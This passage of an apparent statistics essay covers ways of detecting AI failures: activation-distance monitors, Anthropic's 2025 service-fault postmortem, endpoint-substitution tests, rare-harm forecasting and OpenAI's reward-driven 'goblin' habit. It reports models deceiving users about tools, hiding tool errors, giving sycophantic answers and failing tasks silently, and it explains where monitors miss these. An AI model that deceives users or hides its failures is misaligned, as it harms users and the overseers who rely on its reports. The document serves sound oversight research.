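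Another experiment in the same paper somewhat weakens the case for using distance. For each of the seven failures, Feng and colleagues added labelled examples of the other six to the classifier's training data. Average recall on the held-out failure rose to 51.8%, well above the 38.1% from adding Mahalanobis distance to the original classifier. Much of the gain came from similarities between the test sets. For instance, adding only the examples of hidden tool use raised recall on missing-tool deception from 0.6% to 28.4%. Labelled examples of a related failure were far more useful than distance. For insecure code, which is unlike the other six, neither approach brought recall above 2%.

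### Models that follow a faulty rule

Anyone who reads the conversation carefully can see the failures in MOOD. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) studied failures that a careful reader might miss. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and by a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, text sentiment and several other subjects.

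The reference sample contained only easy questions with Alice-type names. The test used hard questions with both types of name, and none of the names had appeared in the reference sample. Even normal test cases therefore differed from the reference sample, so a detector had to distinguish the change of rule from changes in difficulty and names.

Averaged over tasks, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. Results varied widely between tasks. Across all the detectors Johnston and colleagues tried, the mean AUROC for squaring numbers was 0.96 with Mistral and 0.97 with Llama. For sentiment it was 0.49 and 0.53, close to chance. For city populations it was 0.91 with Mistral but 0.49 with Llama, even though Llama had learned to answer differently for the two types of name.

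Johnston and colleagues found that the choice of distance measure made little difference. Across tasks and layers, AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor, which checks whether a point lies in a sparser region than its neighbours. Giving the detector unlabelled test data helped more. A version of the SPECTRE score, which looks for directions where the test data vary more than the reference sample, reached AUROCs of 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. This score can't catch the first anomaly because it needs test data that already contain anomalies.

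In an earlier version of this test, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every abnormal one used Bob, so a detector could do well just by responding to the absence of "Alice". When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for each type of prompt, Mahalanobis distance on Mistral did no better on any task except modular addition, and often did much worse, so some of the earlier success must have come from an unfamiliar name.

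A faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. On questions where both rules gave the same answer, the AUROC was 0.828 for Mistral and 0.750 for Llama, slightly higher than the 0.790 and 0.712 on questions where they differed. Since there was no error to detect in the first group, the detector was evidently responding to the name or to the rule in use. This could help an auditor find a faulty rule before it does damage, but a high score is not evidence that the answer is wrong.

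### Feature vectors of very different lengths

Mahalanobis distance describes a reference sample well if the data form a single cloud shaped like a normal distribution. Müller and Hein (2025) checked this on image classifiers in *Mahalanobis++*. The usual detector for these classifiers fits a separate mean for each class but one covariance for all classes, and scores an image by its distance from the nearest mean.

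If the feature vectors of a class followed a Gaussian distribution in a thousand dimensions, they would all have nearly the same length. In many of the networks, however, the lengths had heavy tails and differed between classes. Images with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were normal or not. A plain black image activates the network weakly, so its feature vector is short and the detector can classify it as normal. With SwinV2, the detector failed 10 of 17 tests on simple artificial images of this sort.

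Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every feature vector by its own length before fitting the means and the covariance. They compared the method with and without this step on 44 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, using thresholds that flagged 5% of normal images. Average recall rose from 57.5% to 65.1%, and 41 of the 44 networks improved. (Müller and Hein count a missed abnormal image as a false positive, so they report a fall from 42.5% to 34.9%.) With this step, SwinV2 passed all 17 simple tests.

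A wrong assumption about the distribution's shape therefore lowers recall. An analyst who sets the threshold by counting normal cases will still get the intended false positive rate on similar data, but can't tell from that rate that the detector is missing more failures than it should.

### When the abnormal cases are closer

A group of abnormal cases can also be closer to the reference mean than normal cases are. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, found this with nine features that summarise how a text's activations change from layer to layer, mostly in a model with 600 million parameters. The reference sample contained 200 to 250 normal texts. On tweets, Mahalanobis distance detected hate speech with an AUROC of 0.444, worse than chance. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine features, so the features did contain information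 that separates hate speech from normal text. For ironic tweets, the AUROC was 0.435 with distance and 0.614 with a classifier trained on labels.

An identity explains how this can happen. Let a group of texts have centre $\nu$ and covariance $C$, and let the reference sample have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Then the average squared distance of the group from the reference mean is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)\big] = (\nu-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C).$$

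The result follows from writing $z-\mu$ as $(z-\nu)+(\nu-\mu)$ and expanding. The cross term averages to zero because $\nu$ is the group's centre. This leaves the squared distance from $\mu$ to $\nu$ plus the group's spread around $\nu$, measured in units of the reference sample's spread.

A group's average squared distance from the reference sample is the sum of a centre term and a spread term, so an abnormal group can have a more distant centre than a normal group and still have members that are closer on average. With nine features, a normal group with the same mean and covariance as the reference sample has a centre term of 0 and a spread term of 9, one for each feature, so its average is 9. An abnormal group whose centre is one standard deviation away, but which has only 0.7 times the variance in every direction, has an average of $1 + 6.3 = 7.3$. In Saghir's held-out hate-speech data,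 the centre term was 0.38 larger than for normal tweets and the spread term was 2.08 smaller.

The spread term grows with the number of dimensions, so the effect could be much larger for full activations. With 3,584 dimensions, a group whose variance is 10% smaller than normal has a spread term 358 lower. Its centre would have to be almost 19 standard deviations from the normal centre to make up for that.

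AUROC depends on comparisons between individual texts, so an average doesn't determine it. Saghir therefore tested the explanation by moving the abnormal points away from their own centre until they were as spread out as the normal ones. For hate speech, this raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545. Spam messages were already more spread out than normal messages, and equalising the spread lowered their AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636, so part of the detector's success on spam had come from that spread.

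These reversals are not universal. In ten further evaluations, distance did better than chance in five, and the other five were inconclusive. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. An analyst could correct a backward ranking by flipping the sign of the score, but discovering the reversal takes labelled examples of the failure, and the detector's main advantage over a classifier is that it doesn't need them.

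Saghir also found that some apparent successes came from text length. One score, Input-D²H, combines how widely a text's tokens are spread in activation space with how far their activations move between layers. It had an AUROC of 0.919 on spam messages, but this fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared spam only with normal messages of similar length, so most of the original result seems to have reflected length. On the same task, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 before length matching and 0.848 after. The comparison is imperfect because matching leaves out many messages that have no counterpart of similar length.

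### The cost of ignoring direction

If an abnormal group has the same covariance as the reference sample, its spread term equals the number of dimensions $d$, so its average squared distance is $d$ plus the squared distance of its centre. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) points out that the score then depends only on how far the group has shifted, not on the direction. A harmless change of language and a dangerous change of behaviour get the same score if they shift the activations equally far.

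Ignoring direction also makes the detector less sensitive. Suppose a failure shifts normally distributed activations along one direction and leaves their spread unchanged. An auditor who knew that direction could measure along it alone and get 50% recall at a 1% false positive rate from a shift of 2.3 standard deviations. Squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the variation in all 3,584 directions, so for normal data it has a standard deviation of about 85, which puts the 1% threshold about 197 above the average. A shift of $\delta$ standard deviations raises the average by $\delta^2$, so 50% recall requires a shift of about 14 standard deviations.

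This fits the results of *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models with up to 26 billion parameters. Mahalanobis distance, fitted to safe data only, separated safe from unsafe inputs with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.91. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, scored between 0.97 and 0.99. But the probe's advantage depends on having suitable labels. In MOOD, the trained classifier caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of familiar kinds but only 31.3% of those of new kinds.

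Their own method is meant to reduce the number of directions without using labels. It converts the activations into a longer list of features, only about a hundred of which are active for any one input. It then sorts the safe inputs into clusters and measures each new input's distance from the nearest cluster, using only the features that are most often active in safe data. This raised the AUROC from 0.913 to 0.937 on LLaMA3 8B and from 0.843 to 0.900 on GPT-oss 20B, but lowered it from 0.901 to 0.856 on Gemma 4 26B. Even the best of these results is below the labelled probe's lowest score.

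### Unfamiliar and wrong

Mahalanobis distance measures how unfamiliar an input's activations are, but unfamiliar inputs and failures overlap only partly. The monitor in MOOD flagged almost every harmless Swahili conversation and hardly any of the false claims about tools. Outliers likewise overlap only partly with contamination in Huber's sense.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a similar criticism of detectors that use a model's features. These detectors test whether an input produces unusual features, not whether it came from an unusual source. If the features don't distinguish usual from unusual sources, no distance measure can separate them. The paper adds that the best distance measure depends on the abnormal data, which the analyst doesn't have when fitting the detector.

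Feng and colleagues saw signs of the first problem in their largest Qwen classifier. Activations from the training distribution lay mostly along a single line, from safe conversations to unsafe ones, and activations from sycophantic and controlling answers lay along it too. The researchers suggest that a model can lose distinctions that don't matter in its training set. An answer could then be unlike anything in the training data and still produce similar activations.

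One way to make distance track failure more closely is to measure it from a reference sample of successes. Naagarajan and Streif (*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, 2026) did this for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools over many steps. Their agents handled simulated airline and retail customer requests. Many failures were silent, meaning that the agent stopped with a polite message and no error but had not finished the task.

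In Naagarajan and Streif's data, 596 of 660 runs (90%) failed, so a robust estimate of the typical run would have described a failure. They could build a useful reference sample only because they knew which 64 runs had succeeded. They scored each run by the step whose activations were furthest from those of the successful runs. When scoring a successful run, they left it out of the reference sample.

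The detector's AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.433 when Naagarajan and Streif asked another language model to judge whether the run had failed. Transcript length explained some of this result, since length alone reached 0.640 and removing its effect lowered the detector's score to 0.679. In a separate comparison of 73 failures without any tool errors against 62 successes, the AUROC was 0.624, with a 95% interval from 0.523 to 0.720. Distance from success therefore contains some information about silent failures, but it ranks a failed run above a successful one only about five times in eight. They recommend using it to decide which runs a person should review first.

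Most deployments have no such record of success for every conversation, so their reference sample is past traffic that nobody has complained about. If an assistant was already hiding tool errors when the developer collected that sample, the conversations in which it did so helped set the mean and covariance, and later ones like them will look normal.

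## The Claude service faults of August and September 2025

User complaints were the first sign of a series of faults in Anthropic's Claude service in August 2025. Bugs in the systems that run the models degraded a small share of the answers, though the models themselves had not changed. The output was therefore a Huber mixture, in which a fraction $\epsilon$ of the answers came from a faulty service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives figures for that fraction, and few companies publish such figures.

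### Three overlapping bugs

The first bug began on 5 August, when some short Sonnet 4 requests went by mistake to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version of the model that could read a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one misrouted message. The share was lower for customers who reached Claude through other companies, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

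The second bug began on 25 August and was caused by a wrong setting on some servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third bug was harder to find. Claude writes by computing a probability for every possible next token and drawing one from the most probable. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong tokens. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, but Anthropic removed it on 26 August because the company believed it had fixed the underlying problem. After that, the same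 prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug could appear or disappear when debugging tools were turned on or off. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 but could never reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

Each bug had its own symptoms, platforms and dates, so the complaints did not point to one cause. In early August, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, after they had persisted and become more frequent.

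### Why the benchmarks missed it

Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It says these evaluations were too noisy and missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Misrouting can affect a benchmark only if its questions go through the same routing as users' requests, so Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

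Even a benchmark that did go through the faulty routing would have needed a very large number of questions. Suppose, as an illustration, that Claude succeeds on 80% of requests normally and on 60% of affected ones. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of requests is affected, the overall success rate falls by only $0.2\,\epsilon$. An auditor compares $n$ requests from before the fault with $n$ from after it, using a one-sided test with a 5% false positive rate, and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fault. The number needed in each arm is about

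$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{(0.2\,\epsilon)^2}.$$

The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve for the 5% and the 80%. The rest of the numerator is the variance of the difference between two single requests.

| Affected share of requests | Fall in success rate (percentage points) | Requests needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (upper limit on Vertex AI) | 0.00008 | 3 trillion |
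| 0.18% (peak on Bedrock) | 0.036 | 15 million |
| 0.8% (Sonnet 4 from 5 August) | 0.16 | 770,000 |
| 16% (Sonnet 4, worst hour) | 3.2 | 1,900 |

The formula squares the share of requests affected, so a fault affecting one-twentieth the share takes 400 times as many requests to detect. Two runs of a 500-question benchmark would have had 35% power in the worst hour but only about 6% in early August, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm. Anthropic handles far more than 770,000 requests, but a person or program has to judge whether each answer was a success.

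A robust estimate would hide the fault. Each request either succeeds or fails, and the median outcome is success whether contamination is 0.8%, 16% or zero. The median is designed to describe the normal service and ignore the rest. The ordinary mean has a breakdown point of zero, so it does change when some requests fail.

A fault is much easier to detect through an event that almost never happens in normal service. Suppose that stray Thai characters normally appear in one English answer in a million, and in one in 10,000 when the second bug is active. (Anthropic does not give the real rates.) In 50,000 answers, an auditor would expect 0.05 cases without the bug and 5 with it. Three or more cases would be strong evidence of the bug, because they would occur in only about one in 50,000 such samples without it, but in 88% of samples with it. If the auditor instead tracked the success rate,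 and every answer with stray Thai characters counted as a failure, finding the same bug would take about 300 million requests per arm.

The count works well because the bug multiplies a tiny rate by 100, while the success rate hardly changes. But the auditor has to know what to count, and anyone who screens many output features at once will need a stricter threshold for each. After the bug occurred, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It also developed evaluations that better separate working from broken versions of the system, and switched to an exact but slightly slower method of finding the most probable tokens. It still asks users to report bad answers, because their specific examples helped it isolate the bugs.

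### The Claude Code regressions of 2026

Some of this happened again in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a new round of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until a fix on 10 April.
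- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its messages short. This hurt the quality of its code, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Only the bug in idle sessions resembles the misrouting of 2025, since it affected some sessions but not others. The instruction to be brief went to everyone who used the affected models in Claude Code, so $\epsilon$ was 100%, but the effect was small. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, though a broader set of evaluations later included one with a drop of 3%. If that means a fall in success rate from 80% to 77%, a test with the same error rates as before needs about 2,200 attempts per arm.

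Anthropic's staff had also been a poor reference sample. Two unrelated experiments, one running only inside the company, made the idle-session bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version, and it runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions.

### Requests that stick to one server

The sample sizes above assume that requests are independent. In August 2025 they weren't, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request went to the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. With independent routing at 0.8%, a user who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. Sticky routing concentrates the same number of bad answers on fewer people. This helps explain why some users saw serious problems while others saw none, and why their reports seemed contradictory.

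In the extreme case, every request in a session goes to the same server. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, an auditor who sends 1,000 test requests in a single session then has a 99.2% chance of finding nothing wrong and a 0.8% chance of finding the faulty service behind every request. Either way, the auditor has sampled one routing decision, although a standard formula would treat the results as 1,000 independent observations. It's better to open many sessions and count each as one observation.

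Stickiness also helps the auditor. If Anthropic groups requests by server, the contamination fraction within each group is close to either 0% or 100%, and by the formula about 50 requests per arm are enough to distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 80%. Suppose there are 125 equally busy servers, one of them faulty. Testing each server against the others takes 125 tests, so each test needs a threshold 125 times stricter to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%. That raises the number to about 140 requests per server, or 18,000 in all, compared with more than 1.5 million for both arms of the ungrouped test. Applying the spectral test for poisoned images to one class at a time helped in the same way.

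An outsider usually can't see which server gave an answer but can group answers by user or conversation. If failures cluster in certain conversations much more than they did in a normal period, a fault that persists within a session is a likely explanation. The comparison with a normal period matters because hard tasks also cluster in conversations.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A two-sample test compares answers to the same prompts from two sources and checks whether both sets could have come from one distribution. Unlike calculating a success rate, this does not require judging the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed such a test for people who use an open model, such as Meta's Llama, through a company that runs it for them. The company may have quantized the model, storing its parameters less precisely to cut costs, without telling its customers.

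Their test measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two distributions, $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)].$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from $P$, $z$ and $z'$ are two answers from $Q$, all to the same prompt, and $k$ measures the similarity of two answers. For $k$, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which the two answers have the same token. The MMD is large when answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source.

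Suppose each answer is a single token, A or B, and the reference model chooses A 80% of the time while the company's version chooses it 50% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Two company answers match with probability 0.5, as do one reference answer and one company answer. The MMD is $0.68 + 0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.18$. It is zero when the distributions are identical. With longer answers, this version of the MMD can also be zero for different distributions, because it compares each position separately and ignores which tokens occur together.

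Samples from identical distributions rarely give an MMD of exactly zero, so the observed value must be compared with the range that chance can produce. One way to estimate that range is to mix the two sets of answers, split them at random into two new sets, and compute the MMD again, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an MMD at least as large as the observed one. This permutation test doesn't require specifying the distribution of normal text.

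In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It was much weaker against the mildest form of quantization, which stores each parameter in 16 bits instead of 32. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a model offered by a particular company. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. At a false positive rate of 1%, fewer than one such result would be expected by chance.

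A different distribution isn't necessarily worse. On programming problems, the MMD between two endpoints correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives a less favourable assessment of the test. It found that the test had power below 20%, and usually near 5%, against quantization of smaller models. It also found large distances between copies of the same model, probably because companies run it on different software, so a rejection may reflect the software alone.

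Dilution is as much of a problem here as it is for success rates. If a share $\epsilon$ of the company's answers comes from a faulty source $G$ and the rest from $P$, the formula gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}\big(P,\,(1-\epsilon)P+\epsilon G\big) = \epsilon^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,G).$$

At 0.8%, this is less than 1/15,000 of the full distance. The test is suited to detecting a company that gives every customer the wrong model, but would almost certainly have missed the misrouting of early August.

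Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test for the mixture directly in resellers that may send part of their traffic to a cheaper model. They repeatedly ask five simple questions, such as a request to pick one of a few numbers, because models differ in which options they tend to pick. With 250 requests, the method reliably detected most complete substitutions among 16 models. It can also estimate the substituted share, but only if the auditor has answers from a list of candidates for $G$, which here is the cheaper model. In simulations with 2,500 requests, the typical error was below two percentage points, which is accurate enough to measure a share of 16% but perhaps not one of 0.8%. Harmless changes, such as a neutral system prompt, often caused the test to reject an honest reseller.

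Other recent work makes the tests cheap enough to run continuously. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use the log probabilities that some companies return with each token. They send the letter "x" and compare the average log probabilities of the first token of the reply. On small, deliberate changes to five open models, this method reached an AUROC of 0.915 at about a thousandth of the cost of the MMD test, which reached 0.670. They then queried 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, though no company confirmed any of them. Only 23% of the endpoints on a large marketplace return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need them. It uses prompts for which the model gives two tokens almost equal probability, so that a slight change in the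 model shifts the balance between them. If a fault affected 0.8% of requests, a test that sent one request an hour would still reach the faulty servers only about once in five days.

An hourly test with a 5% false positive rate produces, on average, more than one false alarm a day. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses e-values, which accumulate evidence over time and let an auditor stop at any moment without inflating the error rate.

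All of these tests respond to changes in wording or token choice, even when the meaning stays the same. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare meanings. Their test has four steps:

1. Collect $k$ answers before a change and $k$ answers after it.
2. Turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute the similarity of pairs of answers.
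3. Measure how far the similarities between old and new answers differ in distribution from the similarities among the old answers.
4. Shuffle the $2k$ answers between the two groups many times and repeat the measurement, to see how often chance gives a difference as large.

The permutation test has to shuffle whole answers. Each answer appears in many pairs, so the similarity scores depend on one another, and shuffling the scores themselves would give an invalid p-value.

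In a trial, Rauba and colleagues asked several models a medical question and told each to act in a certain role. With GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the four medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, changed the answers significantly, but five of the eight combinations of these models with other roles, such as comedian, did. The pattern was much less clear with smaller models. Rauba and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual and call for stronger empirical evidence.

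The test assumes that answers are exchangeable, meaning that if the change had no effect, any reordering of the $2k$ answers would be equally likely. Sticky routing violates this assumption. If all the old answers come from a session on one server and all the new ones from another, the test may report a change when only the servers differ. An auditor can avoid this by collecting answers from many sessions and shuffling whole sessions. The test also can't detect anything that its measure of meaning leaves out, and a single Thai word in a long, correct answer may hardly affect that measure.

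### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test sample of practical size. If one prompt in 100,000 gets a model to explain how to make a poison, a test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it, but a service that receives a billion prompts a day will give such explanations about 10,000 times daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts such failures from near misses.

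For each test prompt, they measure the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. This may be tiny and still differ a great deal between prompts. They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that the highest values of many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the share $S$ of prompts that score above a high value $\psi$ falls off exponentially:

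$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$, the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. They use this as their forecast of the highest score among $n$ prompts in deployment.

Suppose the line predicts that one prompt in 100 scores above −2.0 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.8. These scores correspond to probabilities of 0.06% and 0.24%. Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.2 to the score. At 100,000 prompts the score is −1.4, so the worst prompt should produce the bad behaviour about 1.7% of the time. At a billion prompts, the worst prompt should produce it 16% of the time.

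Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models, mainly with questions about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is worse for safety than being too high.

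A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and was too low 72% of the time. It did worse because ordinary prompts determine most of the curve. The Gumbel method uses only the ten highest scores, whose weight a robust estimator would reduce. Its forecast therefore depends heavily on which prompts are in the test, and one wrongly scored prompt among the ten can change it substantially.

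Most of these results also rely on an approximation. Measuring $p$ by sampling answers takes a lot of computation, so Jones and colleagues usually computed the probability of one particular harmful sentence. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the probability of any harmful answer. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by how much less likely it is under the original model. This matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires access to the model's parameters. They also found that sampling one answer per prompt can miss most of the requests that a model will answer harmfully after repeated attempts. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of a set of harmful requests when asked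 once, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

The forecast also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that the pattern in the top ten scores continues. Jones and colleagues checked deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, but a real one can be millions of times larger. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show that the forecast can be far too low if deployment contains a rare kind of prompt missing from the test. The deployment prompts are then a Huber mixture whose $\epsilon$ is too small for the test to include any of $G$, so the ten highest scores all come from $F$. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They suggest training the model so that its highest scores become easier to extrapolate. In two artificial settings, this cut the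 squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60.

Server faults are even harder to forecast from tests. The bugs of 25 and 26 August did not exist when Anthropic tested the models for release, so even a perfect forecast from those tests would not have included them.

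## Two changes in ChatGPT's habits: goblins and flattery

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1, a new version of the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI began checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to count those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%.

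The creatures turned up in metaphors, but the answers were mostly fine and no server was faulty. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists some that users reported, including an explanation that "ovens are filthy little goblins". One such answer is harmless, so the failure was distributional, meaning that it lay in how often these metaphors appeared across many answers. OpenAI did not find the counts especially alarming at the time.

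### From one personality to the rest of ChatGPT

A few months later, with GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI looked at which users were getting them. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities. One of them, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that told the model to be a playful mentor and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions, relative to that of all other responses, was therefore

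$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78.$$

The cause was a reward used in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to give answers that score well. OpenAI compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task without those words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the data sets examined.

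OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI also describes a loop that can spread a tic further, in which developers reuse a model's answers as training examples and the next model learns the tic directly from them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins.

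Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of leak in small models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on answers that always included "goblin", under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Afterwards the model used the word in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under other prompts. They argue that a habit spreads when the training prompt evokes a character close to the model's default one. When the training prompt was Playful Mentor, which sounds much like Nerdy, the habit was 61.9 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others, so it mostly did not spread. This suggests that the reuse of old answers was important in ChatGPT's case, though small models that learn from direct examples are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in a large one.

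OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, not to mention goblins and similar creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Zhao and colleagues tested a more general remedy, a penalty for changing the model's answers under its default prompt. The penalty cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% and left the habit intact under the training prompt.

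### A screen for every word

OpenAI counted "goblin" because somebody had noticed it. To find such a word unprompted, an auditor could compare the frequencies of all words in two versions of the model. Let $p_w$ and $p'_w$ be the shares of responses that contain the word $w$ before and after the change. The change in log frequency, and the word's score, are

$$d_w = \log\frac{p'_w}{p_w}, \qquad s_w = \frac{d_w - \mathrm{median}(d)}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}(d)}.$$

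Subtracting the median removes anything that affects all words alike, such as longer answers. The scaled MAD measures how much a typical word's frequency changes from one version to the next.

OpenAI has not published that spread. Suppose the median change is 0 and the scaled MAD is 0.1, which means most words move by less than about 10%. "Goblin" has a log change of $\log 2.75 = 1.01$ and a score of about 10, and "gremlin" scores 4.2, so both would stand out. If ordinary words moved three times as much, "goblin" would still score 3.4, but "gremlin" would drop to 1.4 and no longer stand out.

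A similar screen has worked on scientific writing. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) tracked 26,657 words in the abstracts of biomedical papers. They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict its frequency $q$ in 2024, then compared it with the actual frequency $p$. The ratio $p/q$ identifies rare words, such as "delves", which was 28 times as frequent as predicted. The gap $p-q$ identifies common ones, such as "potential", whose share of abstracts was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted. They set thresholds that most words fell well below in the years before COVID, and 454 words exceeded them in 2024.

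The gap also gives a lower limit on Huber's $\epsilon$. If a share $\epsilon$ of abstracts went through a language model, and the word appears in a share $g$ of those and $q$ of the rest, then

$$p - q = (1-\epsilon)q + \epsilon g - q = \epsilon(g-q) \le \epsilon.$$

The increased use of "potential" alone implies that writers had used language models on at least 5.2% of the abstracts, if nothing else made the word more common. Kobak and colleagues raised this minimum to 13.5% by combining many words, but they could not tell which abstracts these were.

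Their screen may well have missed "goblin", because it left out words that appeared in fewer than one abstract in 10,000, and "goblin" could be rarer than that in ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT has enough traffic for an auditor to use a much lower cut-off, but rare words have noisier frequencies, so the auditor would need to compare each word with others about as rare.

### Why significance lets too much through

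The more familiar approach is to test whether each word's change in frequency is statistically significant. The change in "goblin" would easily be significant, but so would the changes in a large part of the vocabulary. For example, suppose a word that normally appears in one response in 10,000 becomes 5% more frequent. In 100 million responses, an auditor would expect 10,000 with the word and find 10,500. The standard deviation of the count is about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, so the z-score against a known baseline is 5.

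The table compares this word with three others, assuming a scaled MAD of 0.1. The starting counts are invented, but the percentage rises for the two creature words come from OpenAI.

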